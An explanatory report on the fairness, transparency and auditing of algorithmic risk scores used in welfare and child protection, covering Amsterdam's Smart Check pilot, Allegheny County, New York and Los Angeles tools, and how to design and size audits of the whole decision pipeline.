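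In later interviews, 13 of the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is a fair reading of the results, but real recruiters have more than six facts about each applicant and more at stake than a few euros.

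Algorithms can also make hiring fairer. The Computing Community Consortium cites a study by Bo Cowgill in which algorithmic résumé screening reduced discrimination against candidates with unusual backgrounds.

### Amsterdam's adjusted model

In the examples so far, people's use of a score undid, preserved or improved its fairness. In Amsterdam, the score itself stopped meeting its fairness standard. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers did by hand. Investigators can ask applicants for bank statements, call them in for meetings and visit their homes, so a wrong flag harms the applicant.

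Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* bases its technical account on the model and on results that the city calculated for the journalists. The city trained the model on past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The table shows how the first version treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality in test data.

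| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants fare worse in the last. The city chose to equalize the second row, so that the same share of each group would be wrongly investigated.

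Equalizing that row would not have equalized the third row. The figures imply that 53 percent of Dutch applicants and 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones.

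To reach its target, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to past applicants with non-Western nationalities whose applications had needed investigation, and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. When the city tested the new version on past applications, the gap in wrong flags by nationality nearly vanished. The reweighting also widened the gap in the last row of the table and a gap between parents and people without children.

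The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, without getting better at finding applications that needed attention. The city ended the pilot that November, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

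### A failure of the score or of the staff?

Staff overrides did not cause the new gap, because the figures count the model's own flags, made before an investigator took over. This is true whether the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, as Lighthouse Reports says, or a person reviewed the same applications, as the Pulitzer Center's article says.

Staff may still have influenced the measurement, since investigators decided which flags were wrong. If they cleared Dutch applicants more readily than non-Dutch applicants with similar paperwork, the model would seem to have wrongly flagged more Dutch people. Nobody has tested this explanation, though it may be relevant that the city had found the same pattern in its caseworkers' own screening, which wrongly picked out women and Dutch nationals more often.

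Other causes come from differences between past records and live cases. More than half of the applications in the training data had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports says the city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but finds it harder to explain why the bias reversed. Reweighting balances the errors for one set of past applicants, but they may not balance when a different mix of people applies.

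Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of them and 10 percent of the men. Women would then have been wrongly flagged 22 percent more often, but a difference that size would often arise by chance. A longer pilot could have shown whether the difference was real. The project's manager wanted another 12 months, but the official in charge decided that the city could not justify continuing with a model that had shown such bias.

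After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found was also biased. The city had at least measured that bias before launching the model, which agencies rarely do. In Rotterdam, an earlier welfare model ranked every recipient in the city from 2017 to 2021, and those in the top tenth faced investigation. The code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented at the top, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it. Rotterdam says it later suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias that the city could not remove.

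### What recurs and what depends on the setting

People who are free to ignore a score often do, including judges in Kentucky and Wisconsin, hiring professionals in the European experiment, and child protection staff. This discretion limits both the harm from a bad score and the benefit from a good one, but it can also affect groups unequally, as it did in Kentucky.

Rules that send some people through a different process also recur. Allegheny County's housing survey applies mainly to people with few records, and the county's child protection default for low scores excludes families with young children. Neither rule mentions race, and testing the main score would not reveal the effect of either. Such rules matter most where staff have little discretion, as in housing, because the rules then determine most decisions.

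A high score can help or harm a person, depending on the setting. County records of jail stays or hospital visits can raise a person's chance of getting housing through one office and of facing a child protection investigation by another. A group with more of these records may gain from one score and lose from the other, even if both are equally accurate.

People's reasons for departing from a score also depend on the purpose of the decision. A call screener who does so usually has a different view of the danger to a child, while a judge may accept the predicted risk and still give a young defendant a shorter sentence. Counting both as overrides would treat the judge's leniency as a mistake.

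Amsterdam's problem could arise anywhere, because it can occur without any human response to the score. Agencies that adjust a score using past cases assume that future cases will be similar. That assumption is riskier when the training data come only from people whom officials chose to investigate, as in Amsterdam and in child protection.

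## Can the people affected see and challenge the process?

An agency could close every gap between groups and still treat a family unfairly. Suppose a county investigates a mother because it confused her records with those of someone with the same name. If the county makes such mistakes equally often in every group, comparing rates between groups will not reveal the problem, and she cannot correct the mistake unless she learns of it.

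Process fairness requires an agency to tell people when it uses a score about them, give reasons for its decisions, correct errors in their records and let them contest the outcome. The result also shouldn't depend on which worker takes the call. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* connects these requirements to the right to due process, because child protection works much like a legal system. Families can hardly take part in decisions about themselves if they never agreed to have their records linked and cannot understand how the score is calculated.

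### What families in Allegheny County can learn

Allegheny County publishes a lot about its tool, including a 241-page technical report, but it does not tell families their own scores. The Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reported that parents' lawyers cannot see the scores either. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, recalled that the county resisted when a judge demanded to know a family's score. Family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed, so the reporters could not identify any family the tool had flagged for investigation.

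The county's rules keep the score within the screening office, but Frank doubts that it always stays there. She told the Associated Press that around 2018 she heard a social worker discuss a mother's score in court. County officials said they could not imagine how that could happen. She also told ABA Journal that a caseworker had said to two other parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Both accounts come from one lawyer, a prominent critic of the tool, and are hard to confirm or refute because the scores are secret.

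Families did not know their scores, so they also could not notice the technical fault that made the tool show some wrong scores. The county told the Associated Press that the fault lasted more than two years. Screeners caught some of the errors because they could look up the correct records.

Some agencies have planned to be more open. In 2022, Douglas County, Colorado, said it would share scores with families who asked, though that helps only parents who know a score exists. Larimer County, also in Colorado, planned to share scores if it adopted the tool it was testing, and a manager there called withholding them unethical. But in late 2023, an ACLU lawyer told ABA Journal that the organisation knew of no agency that gave scores to investigated parents or their lawyers.

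### Why agencies withhold scores

Allegheny County officials gave the Associated Press several reasons for not sharing scores with parents. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, worried that parents who learned their scores might avoid services they needed. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the call screeners, was torn about sharing scores because the scoring tool is so complex. When a judge asked for a score, the county said it did not want to influence the case. Dalton also pointed out that if a case goes to court, both sides have lawyers and the judge hears evidence.

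The concern that the score could influence judges is reasonable, since a 20 with no explanation could look like proof of danger. But the county could give the score to the family's lawyer without offering it as evidence. A court's protection also reaches few families, because most investigations end without a removal.

The argument about services is weaker. If anything deters parents, it is probably the county's use of their records, which is already public knowledge. Some of Frank's clients asked her whether the county was watching them because they used public assistance, and she could not answer. By 2022 the county had removed welfare payments and food stamps from the model, so a clear answer might have reassured them.

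Complexity is an obstacle for agency officials as well as parents. *Not magic*, a 2023 Associated Press investigation by Ho and Burke, found that the head of Los Angeles County's child welfare agency could not explain how its tool worked, and that a Larimer County spokeswoman did not know which variables its tool used. The developers of both tools reply that they publish a description of the data fields for every model an agency has fully adopted. But a family needs to know which of its own records raised its score, and a general list of fields cannot show that.

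### New York City's hidden reviews

New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services, has used a risk model since 2018 to choose open investigations for extra review. NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's yearly list of such systems, shows that the agency was still using it in 2025. The review unit can check only about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse within two years. The highest estimate becomes the score for the case.

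A flag can make an investigation more intrusive. Reviewers may tell investigators to interview more people, consult the agency's lawyers or bring in clinical experts, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). The agency does not tell the family, the family's lawyers or the caseworker about the flag. A lawyer at Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that the material the agency hands over in court cases contains no sign that it uses such a tool.

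The agency withholds the scores from the reviewers as well. This may keep a high score from biasing them, though they presumably know the model selects cases it scores as high risk. But it also means nobody working on the case can notice a score that looks wrong.

The Markup obtained the agency's internal audit of an earlier version of the model, which used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the caretaker's mental health. The agency acknowledged in the audit that because severe harm is so rare, the model's predictions about hundreds of cases were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". The audit also found that the model predicted past harm better than the agency's old criteria, such as whether a child was under one. The model may therefore be the best available way to choose cases for review, even though most of the families it flags would never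 have experienced the harm it predicts.

The agency has since retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022 and extended it to cases in a separate programme called CARES. The city's report gives the size of the training data and describes the inputs in general terms, but it does not list the variables or give error rates.

According to Defector's critical article *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), the agency argues that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. The argument leaves out the burden of the review itself. The agency told The Markup that it had not studied how the reviews affect case outcomes and that an experiment was not feasible. It might still learn about those effects by comparing families just above and just below the cut-off for review.

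The agency reported five other tools for 2025. One helps allocate 100 housing vouchers by identifying families at risk of homelessness. Notice matters here too, because a family with a low score may miss the chance of a voucher without knowing that the agency ranked it.

### Old records and the disability complaint

An accurate record can still be misleading. Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother, told The Markup that the city had investigated her twice and found nothing. She suspects that an ex-boyfriend made the first report and an angry business partner the second. Calls to the agency count towards a family's score, so false reports can raise it even after investigators have cleared the parent.

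In Allegheny County, the main complaint is about the model's use of health and benefit records. It has at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and whether anyone in the household received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for disabled people. Ho and Burke cite an ACLU audit, which found that using county mental and behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023), which worked on the audit, objects that such markers cast "permanent suspicion" on families and give them no recourse. For example, a parent who recovers from an addiction cannot erase the treatment record.

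The county responds that these records help predict removal, that disabled parents may need extra support, and that it has sometimes taken disability-related data out of the model. Traci LaLiberte, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Ho and Burke that disabled people are overrepresented in the child welfare system, but that there is no evidence they harm their children more often. If she is right, the records may predict removal partly because agencies treat disabled parents more harshly.

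The best-known case involves Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who have developmental disabilities. In 2021 they took their baby daughter to hospital because she had stopped drinking her bottles and become dehydrated, and the county then placed her in foster care. The county will not disclose the score, so the parents cannot find out whether it made a difference. It may not have, because a report about a dehydrated baby could well have led to an investigation anyway.

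Frank, who represents Andrew Hackney, filed a federal civil rights complaint in October 2022. Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) first reported the US Justice Department's interest in the tool in January 2023. According to Frank, the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023 into whether such tools lead to discrimination that violates the Americans with Disabilities Act. In its December 2023–January 2024 issue, ABA Journal described the investigation as still under way, and the department declined to comment. It is unclear whether the investigation has since ended.

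### How algorithms changed casework at one agency

Caseworkers' records can also make a process inconsistent. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report on two years of observation at a child welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithms. The researchers studied how the algorithms interacted with the agency's rules and caseworkers' judgment.

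They found that faults in the tools disrupted the agency's procedures and led to inconsistent, unreliable decisions. Caseworkers, already short of time and resources, then had to correct these procedures and decisions, which the researchers call repair work. A family's outcome can therefore depend on whether its caseworker has time to fix a problem.

When workers enter data by hand, the same family could also get two different scores if one worker records a missed appointment as a refusal to cooperate and another as a transport problem. Allegheny County's model avoids this by taking its data directly from government databases. But *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) points out that systematic errors in such automated tools can go unnoticed for a long time, as happened with the county's wrong scores.

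Saxena and Guha also describe a simple tool that helped caseworkers take account of trauma in a family's life and led to better outcomes. However, the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. Their study covers one agency, so it cannot show how common these problems are elsewhere.

### What parents and social workers call fair

Cheng and colleagues asked four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had social work experience, what would make a child protection algorithm fair. In interviews of about 90 minutes, the participants examined invented cases modelled on Allegheny County's data. For each of five characteristics, including race and use of public assistance, they considered three possible rules.

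| Rule | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|
| The algorithm should have equal error rates across groups | 66.7% |
| It should label the same share of each group high risk | 43.3% |
| It should ignore the characteristic | 41.7% |

The participants rarely all agreed on whether two particular children should get the same prediction. Many would also accept unequal accuracy between groups if equalising it made the tool less accurate overall. One student wanted the algorithm to prioritise people of colour, reasoning that a fair system should direct help to those who need it, but this makes sense only if a high score leads to help.

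The study had only 12 participants, so its percentages are weak evidence about parents or social workers in general. The researchers recruited the parents through social media and parent groups, not because an agency had investigated them. The three rules also concern only the predictions, so the answers do not show how much people value notice or a chance to appeal. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some uses of algorithms, but worried about bias and wanted a person involved in the decisions.

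### Does a human decider make the process fair?

Agencies often defend their tools by saying that a person makes the decision. This is a safeguard if that person can recognise a bad score and act on it, which requires enough time, the right information, the authority to disagree, and feedback on how past decisions turned out.

Staff often have little time to make these decisions. Dalton told the Associated Press that Allegheny County's staff make 14,000 to 16,000 of them a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The screener, who can override the score, has usually heard only from the person reporting the family. The parents get to explain themselves only after the county has decided to investigate, and the investigator who hears their account doesn't see the score.

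Workers also need to understand what the score measures, and some in Douglas County did not. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool there, but workers tended to explain away scores they disagreed with. This protects a family from a bad score only if the worker's own judgment is better than the score.

Allegheny County's public statements are inconsistent about whether staff can override the tool. Its Department of Human Services states on its website that when a score reaches the highest levels, the allegations "must be investigated". Yet county officials say that staff can always override the tool, and supervisors have often done so. A parent who reads the website could reasonably conclude that staff had no choice but to investigate.

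Without feedback, workers cannot learn which of their overrides were mistakes, but they may still get the blame. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* warns of "moral crumple zones", in which workers take responsibility for decisions that an algorithm partly made.

Talking to a person does not guarantee a fair hearing either. Ho and Burke report that a social worker asked Andrew Hackney how often he fed his daughter, and scolded him when he answered twice a day. He struggled to explain that the girl's mother, grandmother and aunt fed her too. But he knew what the worker had misunderstood, while he could not know whether the algorithm's score contained a mistake.

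### Was unaided judgment easier to challenge?

Supporters of the tools can fairly reply that the old process was not very open either, since Allegheny County gave its screeners little guidance on how to weigh a family's records. An ethics review that the county commissioned before the launch concluded that the tool was appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. The county also says that staff without the tool often closed high-risk cases and investigated low-risk ones, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because the model's own scores determined which cases counted as high or low risk.

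People also discriminate without algorithms. The Justice Department found that Arizona's child welfare agency had discriminated against disabled parents, and that its concerns about one mother were based on "stereotypes and speculation" rather than anything she had done.

In one way, a model is easier to examine than a person. The ACLU's auditors could rerun Allegheny County's model without certain records, which nobody can do with a screener's judgment. But the auditors needed county data that an individual parent does not have. A parent can ask a caseworker to explain a concern and then dispute it, but can't dispute a score that the agency keeps secret.

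The weakness of the old process is therefore a good reason to use a score if the score improves decisions, but not a reason to hide it. An agency could keep its model and still tell each investigated family which records raised its score, correct any that are wrong, and have someone with the power to change the decision hear the family's objections.

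## What should an audit of the whole decision pipeline measure?

An audit of a decision pipeline follows cases from the first report to the final result and compares groups at every step. An audit of the totals alone can miss differences between groups. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of jobseekers with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. Over the five years to September 2022, men and women did about equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs the agency shortlisted women at 79 percent of the men's rate.

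The table lists what an agency would need to measure. Auditors should break down each measure by race, income and disability, and by combinations of these where there are enough cases.

| Measure | Data needed | What a gap would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Who is reported | Referrals per 1,000 children, by type of reporter; hospital records | Unequal danger or unequal reporting |
| Accuracy of the score | Scores as staff see them, with later outcomes | A fault in the model or its target |
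| Missing data | Share of families with no score, a short history or no recorded race | A score that works worse for some groups |
| Use of the score | A log of who opened it, when, and what the screen showed | Unequal access or uptake |
| Overrides, in both directions | Score band, default, decision and reason | Selective use of the score |
| Decisions at equal score | Score and decision for every referral | Unequal responses by staff, or uneven rules |
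| Decisions at equal need | An estimate of need for cases that staff closed as well as those they investigated | Unwarranted disparity |
| Differences between workers | Worker, shift and office for each decision | Inconsistent practice |
| Later steps | Cases opened, help offered and used, removals, and waiting times | Unequal treatment or access after screening |
| Results outside the agency | Injuries, hospital admissions and deaths | Unequal protection |
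| Notice and correction | Families told, errors fixed, decisions changed after an objection | An unequal chance to challenge the process |

### Who is reported and what the records leave out

A high number of referrals for one group can mean more danger or quicker reporting. To separate the two, auditors need evidence that does not depend on someone making a first report. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) addresses this problem for damaged street trees in New York City, using 223,416 requests from the public. Once one resident has reported a hazard, the researchers know it exists, so the speed of further reports shows how readily people nearby report hazards. The study estimates that residents took 2.2 days to report one type of serious hazard in one area and 4.3 days in another.

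This method would be hard to copy in child protection, because a second report about a family may concern something new, and the agency's response to the first may have changed the situation. Auditors could instead compare referral rates among children who came to hospital with similar injuries. That would still miss most neglect, which often leaves no injury.

Some people never enter the records. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found no candidates aged 55 or over in the pipeline, although people of that age make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. An auditor who compared only the candidates in the system would not have noticed their absence.

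An audit should check the score itself for differences between groups, as a study in Los Angeles County did. Since August 2021, the county's child protection agency has used a risk score to flag about a tenth of new investigations for closer supervision and extra support. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, tested the score on 69,403 past records. Among children whose investigations would have been flagged, 58 percent of Black children, 56 percent of Hispanic children and 53 percent of white children entered foster care within two years. By this measure, a flag meant about the same for each group. But the tool would have flagged 48 percent of the Black children who later entered care, compared with 42 percent of the white children and 37 percent of the Hispanic children. If a flag brings useful help, Hispanic families whose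 children later enter care are the most likely to miss it.

The comparison by race left out 5,646 records with no race recorded, or 8 percent of the total. It also left out Native American children, because there were only 85 of them. The score uses only the county's own child protection records, so a family with a long history in a neighbouring county can look like a family with no history. If such families are more common in one group, the score will understate that group's risk.

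Los Angeles also kept data from other departments, such as benefit records, out of the model, partly because residents had asked for this. Auditors still need some of that data to compare poor families with others. Disability is harder to measure because government records show it mostly for parents who use public services, so a comparison based on them may count a parent with private care as having no disability.

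### What staff do with the score

An agency's software has to record when a worker opened a score and exactly what the screen showed, because the agency cannot work out later whether the worker looked at it. It also helps to record the worker's own judgment before the score appears. *Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) describes a Danish pilot in which social workers rated each child's risk from 1 to 10, saw an algorithm's rating, and could then change their own. They changed it in 21 percent of cases. One worker gave a 16-year-old a 4, saw that the algorithm gave a 10, and settled on 8. However, workers who record a judgment first may defend it, as the teams in Douglas County perhaps did.

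Los Angeles has a good template for logging decisions. In July 2025, three offices began using low scores to pick out investigations that they might safely close at the start. An addendum to the county's model report (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a three-month monitoring plan. Each week, managers report whether staff reviewed each flagged referral, why they rejected it or held a meeting about it, and what they decided. The researchers then look for later referrals of the same children. The plan covers the referrals that staff chose not to review, which most agencies would not record. But its published measures do not include a comparison by race.

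Auditors need to count overrides in each direction separately. Suppose a tool recommends investigating 100 referrals and closing 100 others in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff close despite advice to investigate | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Staff investigate despite advice to close | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All overrides | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Families investigated | 90 of 200 (45%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

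The override rates are identical, yet staff investigate group B's families much more often.

Comparing decisions at the same score shows how staff respond to the score, but only a comparison at equal need can show whether a gap is unwarranted. In an audit of New York's parks department, Laufer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in inspection rates between richer and poorer neighbourhoods. But when they compared trees at the same predicted risk, inspections clearly favoured poorer areas. This adjustment is subject to the selective labels problem, because inspectors rate only the trees they visit. The researchers used a model trained on inspected trees to predict the risk of the others, which works only if inspected and uninspected trees with similar records are about equally dangerous.

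Chance can make workers look more different than they are. Suppose a screener decides 100 referrals of Black families and 100 of white families, and screens in 44 percent on average. Even if the screener treats both groups alike, chance will often produce a gap of 10 points, and the margin of error on the gap is about 14 points either way. Publishing a ranking of individual screeners would therefore mostly reward and punish them for luck. Auditors should check whether the gaps vary more between workers than chance would produce, and compare only workers who receive a similar mix of calls.

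### Later steps and results outside the agency

An audit should measure delays as well as decisions. Laufer and colleagues found that, at the same level of risk, a neighbourhood with 10 percent higher income got inspections about a day sooner and, once inspected, got repairs about two days sooner. In child protection, the equivalent would be the wait for a treatment place or a first visit. Two groups might receive drug treatment equally often, but one might get it only after a court has removed the child.

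To find out whether the decisions protected children, auditors need outcomes that the agency does not decide. In Los Angeles, the developers linked child protection records to death records. The score would have flagged 10 of the 19 children who died by homicide (about 53 percent) before their deaths, compared with about 10 percent of the children who did not die. This is good evidence that the score reflects serious danger, but 19 deaths are too few to compare protection between groups.

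Hospital visits are far more common, so they are more useful for that purpose. Auditors should count all injuries of a given type, not just those a doctor recorded as abuse, because doctors may suspect abuse more readily in some families. They also need to allow for families who avoid hospitals or live far from one.

The Barcelona agency could not measure outcomes because it did not systematically collect data on what happened to candidates after it sent a shortlist to an employer. It also kept no record of which candidates the platform had left out of the search results, and its staff did not record how they chose search terms or why they rejected people. Galdón-Clavell could measure gaps in shortlisting but often could not tell whether the software or the staff had caused them.

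Barcelona also shows why one audit is not enough. The gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022. Agencies should repeat the same measures at least yearly and after every change to the model, its cut-offs or the rules around it. They should also keep the old definitions alongside any new ones, so that they can tell whether a gap has changed or only the way it is measured.

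### How to tell whether the tool caused a change

All these measures can show that a gap changed after an agency introduced a score, but not that the score caused the change. To establish the cause, auditors need to estimate what would have happened without the score, which they can do in five main ways.

| Design | What auditors compare | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized access | Cases where a random draw let staff see the score, and the rest | Staff do not apply what they learn from scored cases to the others |
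| Chance variation in access | Cases where staff happened to have the score, and cases where they did not | The accident has nothing to do with the kind of case or worker |
| Staggered rollout | Changes in offices that have the tool, and in offices still waiting for it | Without the tool, gaps would have changed alike in both |
| Just above and below a cut-off | Families who barely get a flag, and families who barely miss one | Nobody can push a score over the line, and nothing else changes there |
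| Before and after, with a control group | Changes in cases the tool can affect, and in cases it cannot | Both would have changed alike, and no other new rule affected only one |

Randomizing access to the score is the most reliable method. The bail trial in Wisconsin did this with a simple setup, in which the case number decided whether the judge saw the score. Imai and colleagues explain that prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers because only one clerk knew which would come next. Court staff also calculated the scores that the judge never saw, which is essential because it lets researchers compare cases with the same score in both groups. The main weakness is that one judge handled both kinds of case. If seeing the scores changed how the judge weighed criminal records, that change would carry over to the cases without scores and hide part of the effect.

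An agency could also randomize the default to separate its effect from the score's. Nobody has done this for Allegheny County. A trial could give one group of referrals no score, another a score alone, and a third a score with a default.

The ethical objection to withholding a score from half the families is strong when there is good evidence that the score helps. Before then, the agency does not know which half is better off. If it can introduce the tool in only a few offices at a time, it can choose the order at random, and every office will eventually get the tool.

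Chance variation is free to use, but auditors can't control how the groups they compare differ. In the western county where only morning teams saw a score, for example, morning and afternoon teams handled different mixes of referrals. A comparison around a cut-off is often more convincing, but it measures only the effect of the flag on families near the cut-off, not the effect of the score as a whole. Auditors couldn't use it to learn about low-scoring families whom staff investigate anyway. Before-and-after studies are the most common and the easiest to get wrong, because agencies rarely introduce a new tool without changing other rules too.

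### What the Los Angeles rollout can and cannot show

Los Angeles County introduced its flag for high-risk investigations in three offices in August 2021, three more in June 2025, seven in February 2026 and five in April 2026. The last office joined in June 2026 and was due to start using the tool in late summer. Auditors could compare how racial gaps changed in each wave of offices with how they changed over the same period in offices still waiting for the tool. Offices that started years earlier would be a poor comparison, because the tool's effects there may still be growing or fading.

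The design has two problems. County managers chose the first offices partly because they seemed ready, and well-run offices may have been improving anyway. The county also launched its early review of low-risk investigations in Palmdale, Santa Clarita and Torrance in July 2025, months before those offices got the high-risk flag. An auditor who treats 2026 as the start of the tool in those offices would mix up the effects of the two programmes.

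The county's own early analysis was simpler. Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022) compares high-risk investigations in the three pilot offices with similar ones elsewhere, where staff could not see the flag. (DCFS is the Department of Children and Family Services.) It reports "no increased likelihood of new case openings", which is true of the average. Among children who did not already have an open case, investigators opened one for 29.0 percent in the pilot offices and 30.1 percent elsewhere. The same slides give the figures by race:

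| Children with a new case opened | Pilot offices | Other offices |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.5% | 27.1% |
| Hispanic | 28.4% | 33.6% |
| White | 48.6% | 34.7% |

The gap between white and Black children was 25 points in the pilot offices and 8 points elsewhere. The published test results imply that the difference between those gaps has a margin of error of about 14 points, or more after allowing for siblings who share a decision. So the difference is probably not just chance. But the table has no figures from before the pilot, and the three offices may always have differed from the rest. It is also unclear who was better off, because an open case can bring both help and monitoring.

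The slides report 12 such tests for race and age groups. With that many, one or two significant results can easily appear by chance. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing a few main comparisons in advance and labelling the rest as exploratory.

### How many referrals does an audit need?

Suppose a county wants to know whether a new score changed the gap in screen-in rates between two groups by 3 percentage points. It needs four cells of data, one for each group before and after the change. If p is the usual screen-in rate and d is the change it wants to detect, the number of referrals in each cell is:

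n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which means that the audit will detect a real 3-point change four times out of five. The 4 is there because chance variation in all four cells adds up. With a screen-in rate of 44 percent:

n = 7.84 × 4 × 0.44 × 0.56 / 0.03² ≈ 8,600

The county needs about 8,600 referrals in each cell, or roughly 34,000 in all. These figures come from extending the standard formula for a gap between two groups, which *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains for many fairness measures. Detecting a 3-point gap at a single time would take about 8,600 referrals in total, so measuring a change in a gap takes four times as much data as measuring the gap itself.

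With fewer referrals, only larger changes are detectable:

| Referrals in each cell | Total | Smallest change an audit would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 12.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 8.8 points |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 6.2 points |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 4.4 points |
| 8,600 | 34,400 | 3.0 points |

Allegheny County had 11,751 neglect referrals in 2017, about half of them involving Black children. To detect a change this small, it would need about three years of data, half from before the change and half from after. A county a tenth of that size would need about 30 years, so most agencies that look for a change this small will get an inconclusive answer.

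The total of 34,000 also assumes groups of equal size. If one group makes up 10 percent of referrals, the total rises to about 95,000, because estimates for the smaller group are less precise. Comparing children in equal need requires an even larger sample. In Michigan, about 14 percent of children would have faced another investigation if left at home. An audit looking for a 3-point change among only those children would need a total sample of about 245,000 children, assuming the same 44 percent rate and equal groups. Accounting for siblings, and for having to estimate which children would have faced another investigation, would raise that total further.

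Combined subgroups run into this limit quickly. The Barcelona agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the men's rate, but Galdón-Clavell warns that this figure comes from only 285 records. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for the range of gaps too small to detect in a given subgroup. It also warns that audits with one fixed threshold for every group raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. An audit report should therefore give a margin of error for every gap and state the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

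This matters most when an agency reports that it found no significant gap. With 500 referrals in each cell, the audit would probably miss an 8-point increase in the racial gap. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors could reverse the usual test and require the agency to show that a gap is smaller than some agreed limit. An agency with too little data would then fail the test instead of passing by default. Small agencies could also pool their data if they use the tool in the same way.

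### The limits of reading 40 files

Statistics can show a gap without explaining it, so auditors also need to read case files. Los Angeles did this in its "racial equity review". The agency's quality improvement staff looked for investigations involving Black children that perhaps should never have started. They selected closed investigations in which the score was in the bottom half, nobody had alleged physical or sexual abuse, and the investigator had confirmed nothing and opened no case. They planned to listen to the hotline calls as well as read the records.

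The staff reviewed 40 referrals involving 81 children. Many came from people legally required to report suspected abuse, most often the police, and many involved domestic violence. The staff judged that the hotline had been right to screen in the referrals, because many of the families needed follow-up and services. They recommended working more closely with the police and looking for ways to help some of these families without an investigation.

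The review produced practical suggestions that a table of rates could not have provided, but it could not show whether the agency treated Black families fairly. It included no comparable files of white families, whom the hotline might have screened out in the same circumstances. Needing services is also a weak reason for an investigation, particularly in a sample chosen because no case followed. Even if 40 randomly chosen files contained no unjustified investigations, the true share could still be as high as about 7 percent.

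A better review would mix files from several groups, hide the family's race where possible, and include referrals that the hotline closed. Reviewers would judge each call using only what the screener knew, then read the investigator's findings. At least some reviewers would come from outside the agency.

The county drew on the review when it designed its early check of low-scoring investigations, so it does not seem to have taken the result as proof that every low-risk investigation was necessary. In the first five months, the three offices flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations (19 percent) that they might be able to close.

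### Auditing a Danish tool without its data

Hansen and colleagues had the opposite problem. They were outsiders with very little access. Danish researchers had built a tool, inspired by Allegheny County's, to help social workers assess reports about children within the 24 hours the law allows. Two municipalities tried it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. The auditors got the model's formula and some documents through a freedom of information request, but they got no training data and no evaluation of the final version. The developers declined to show them the code.

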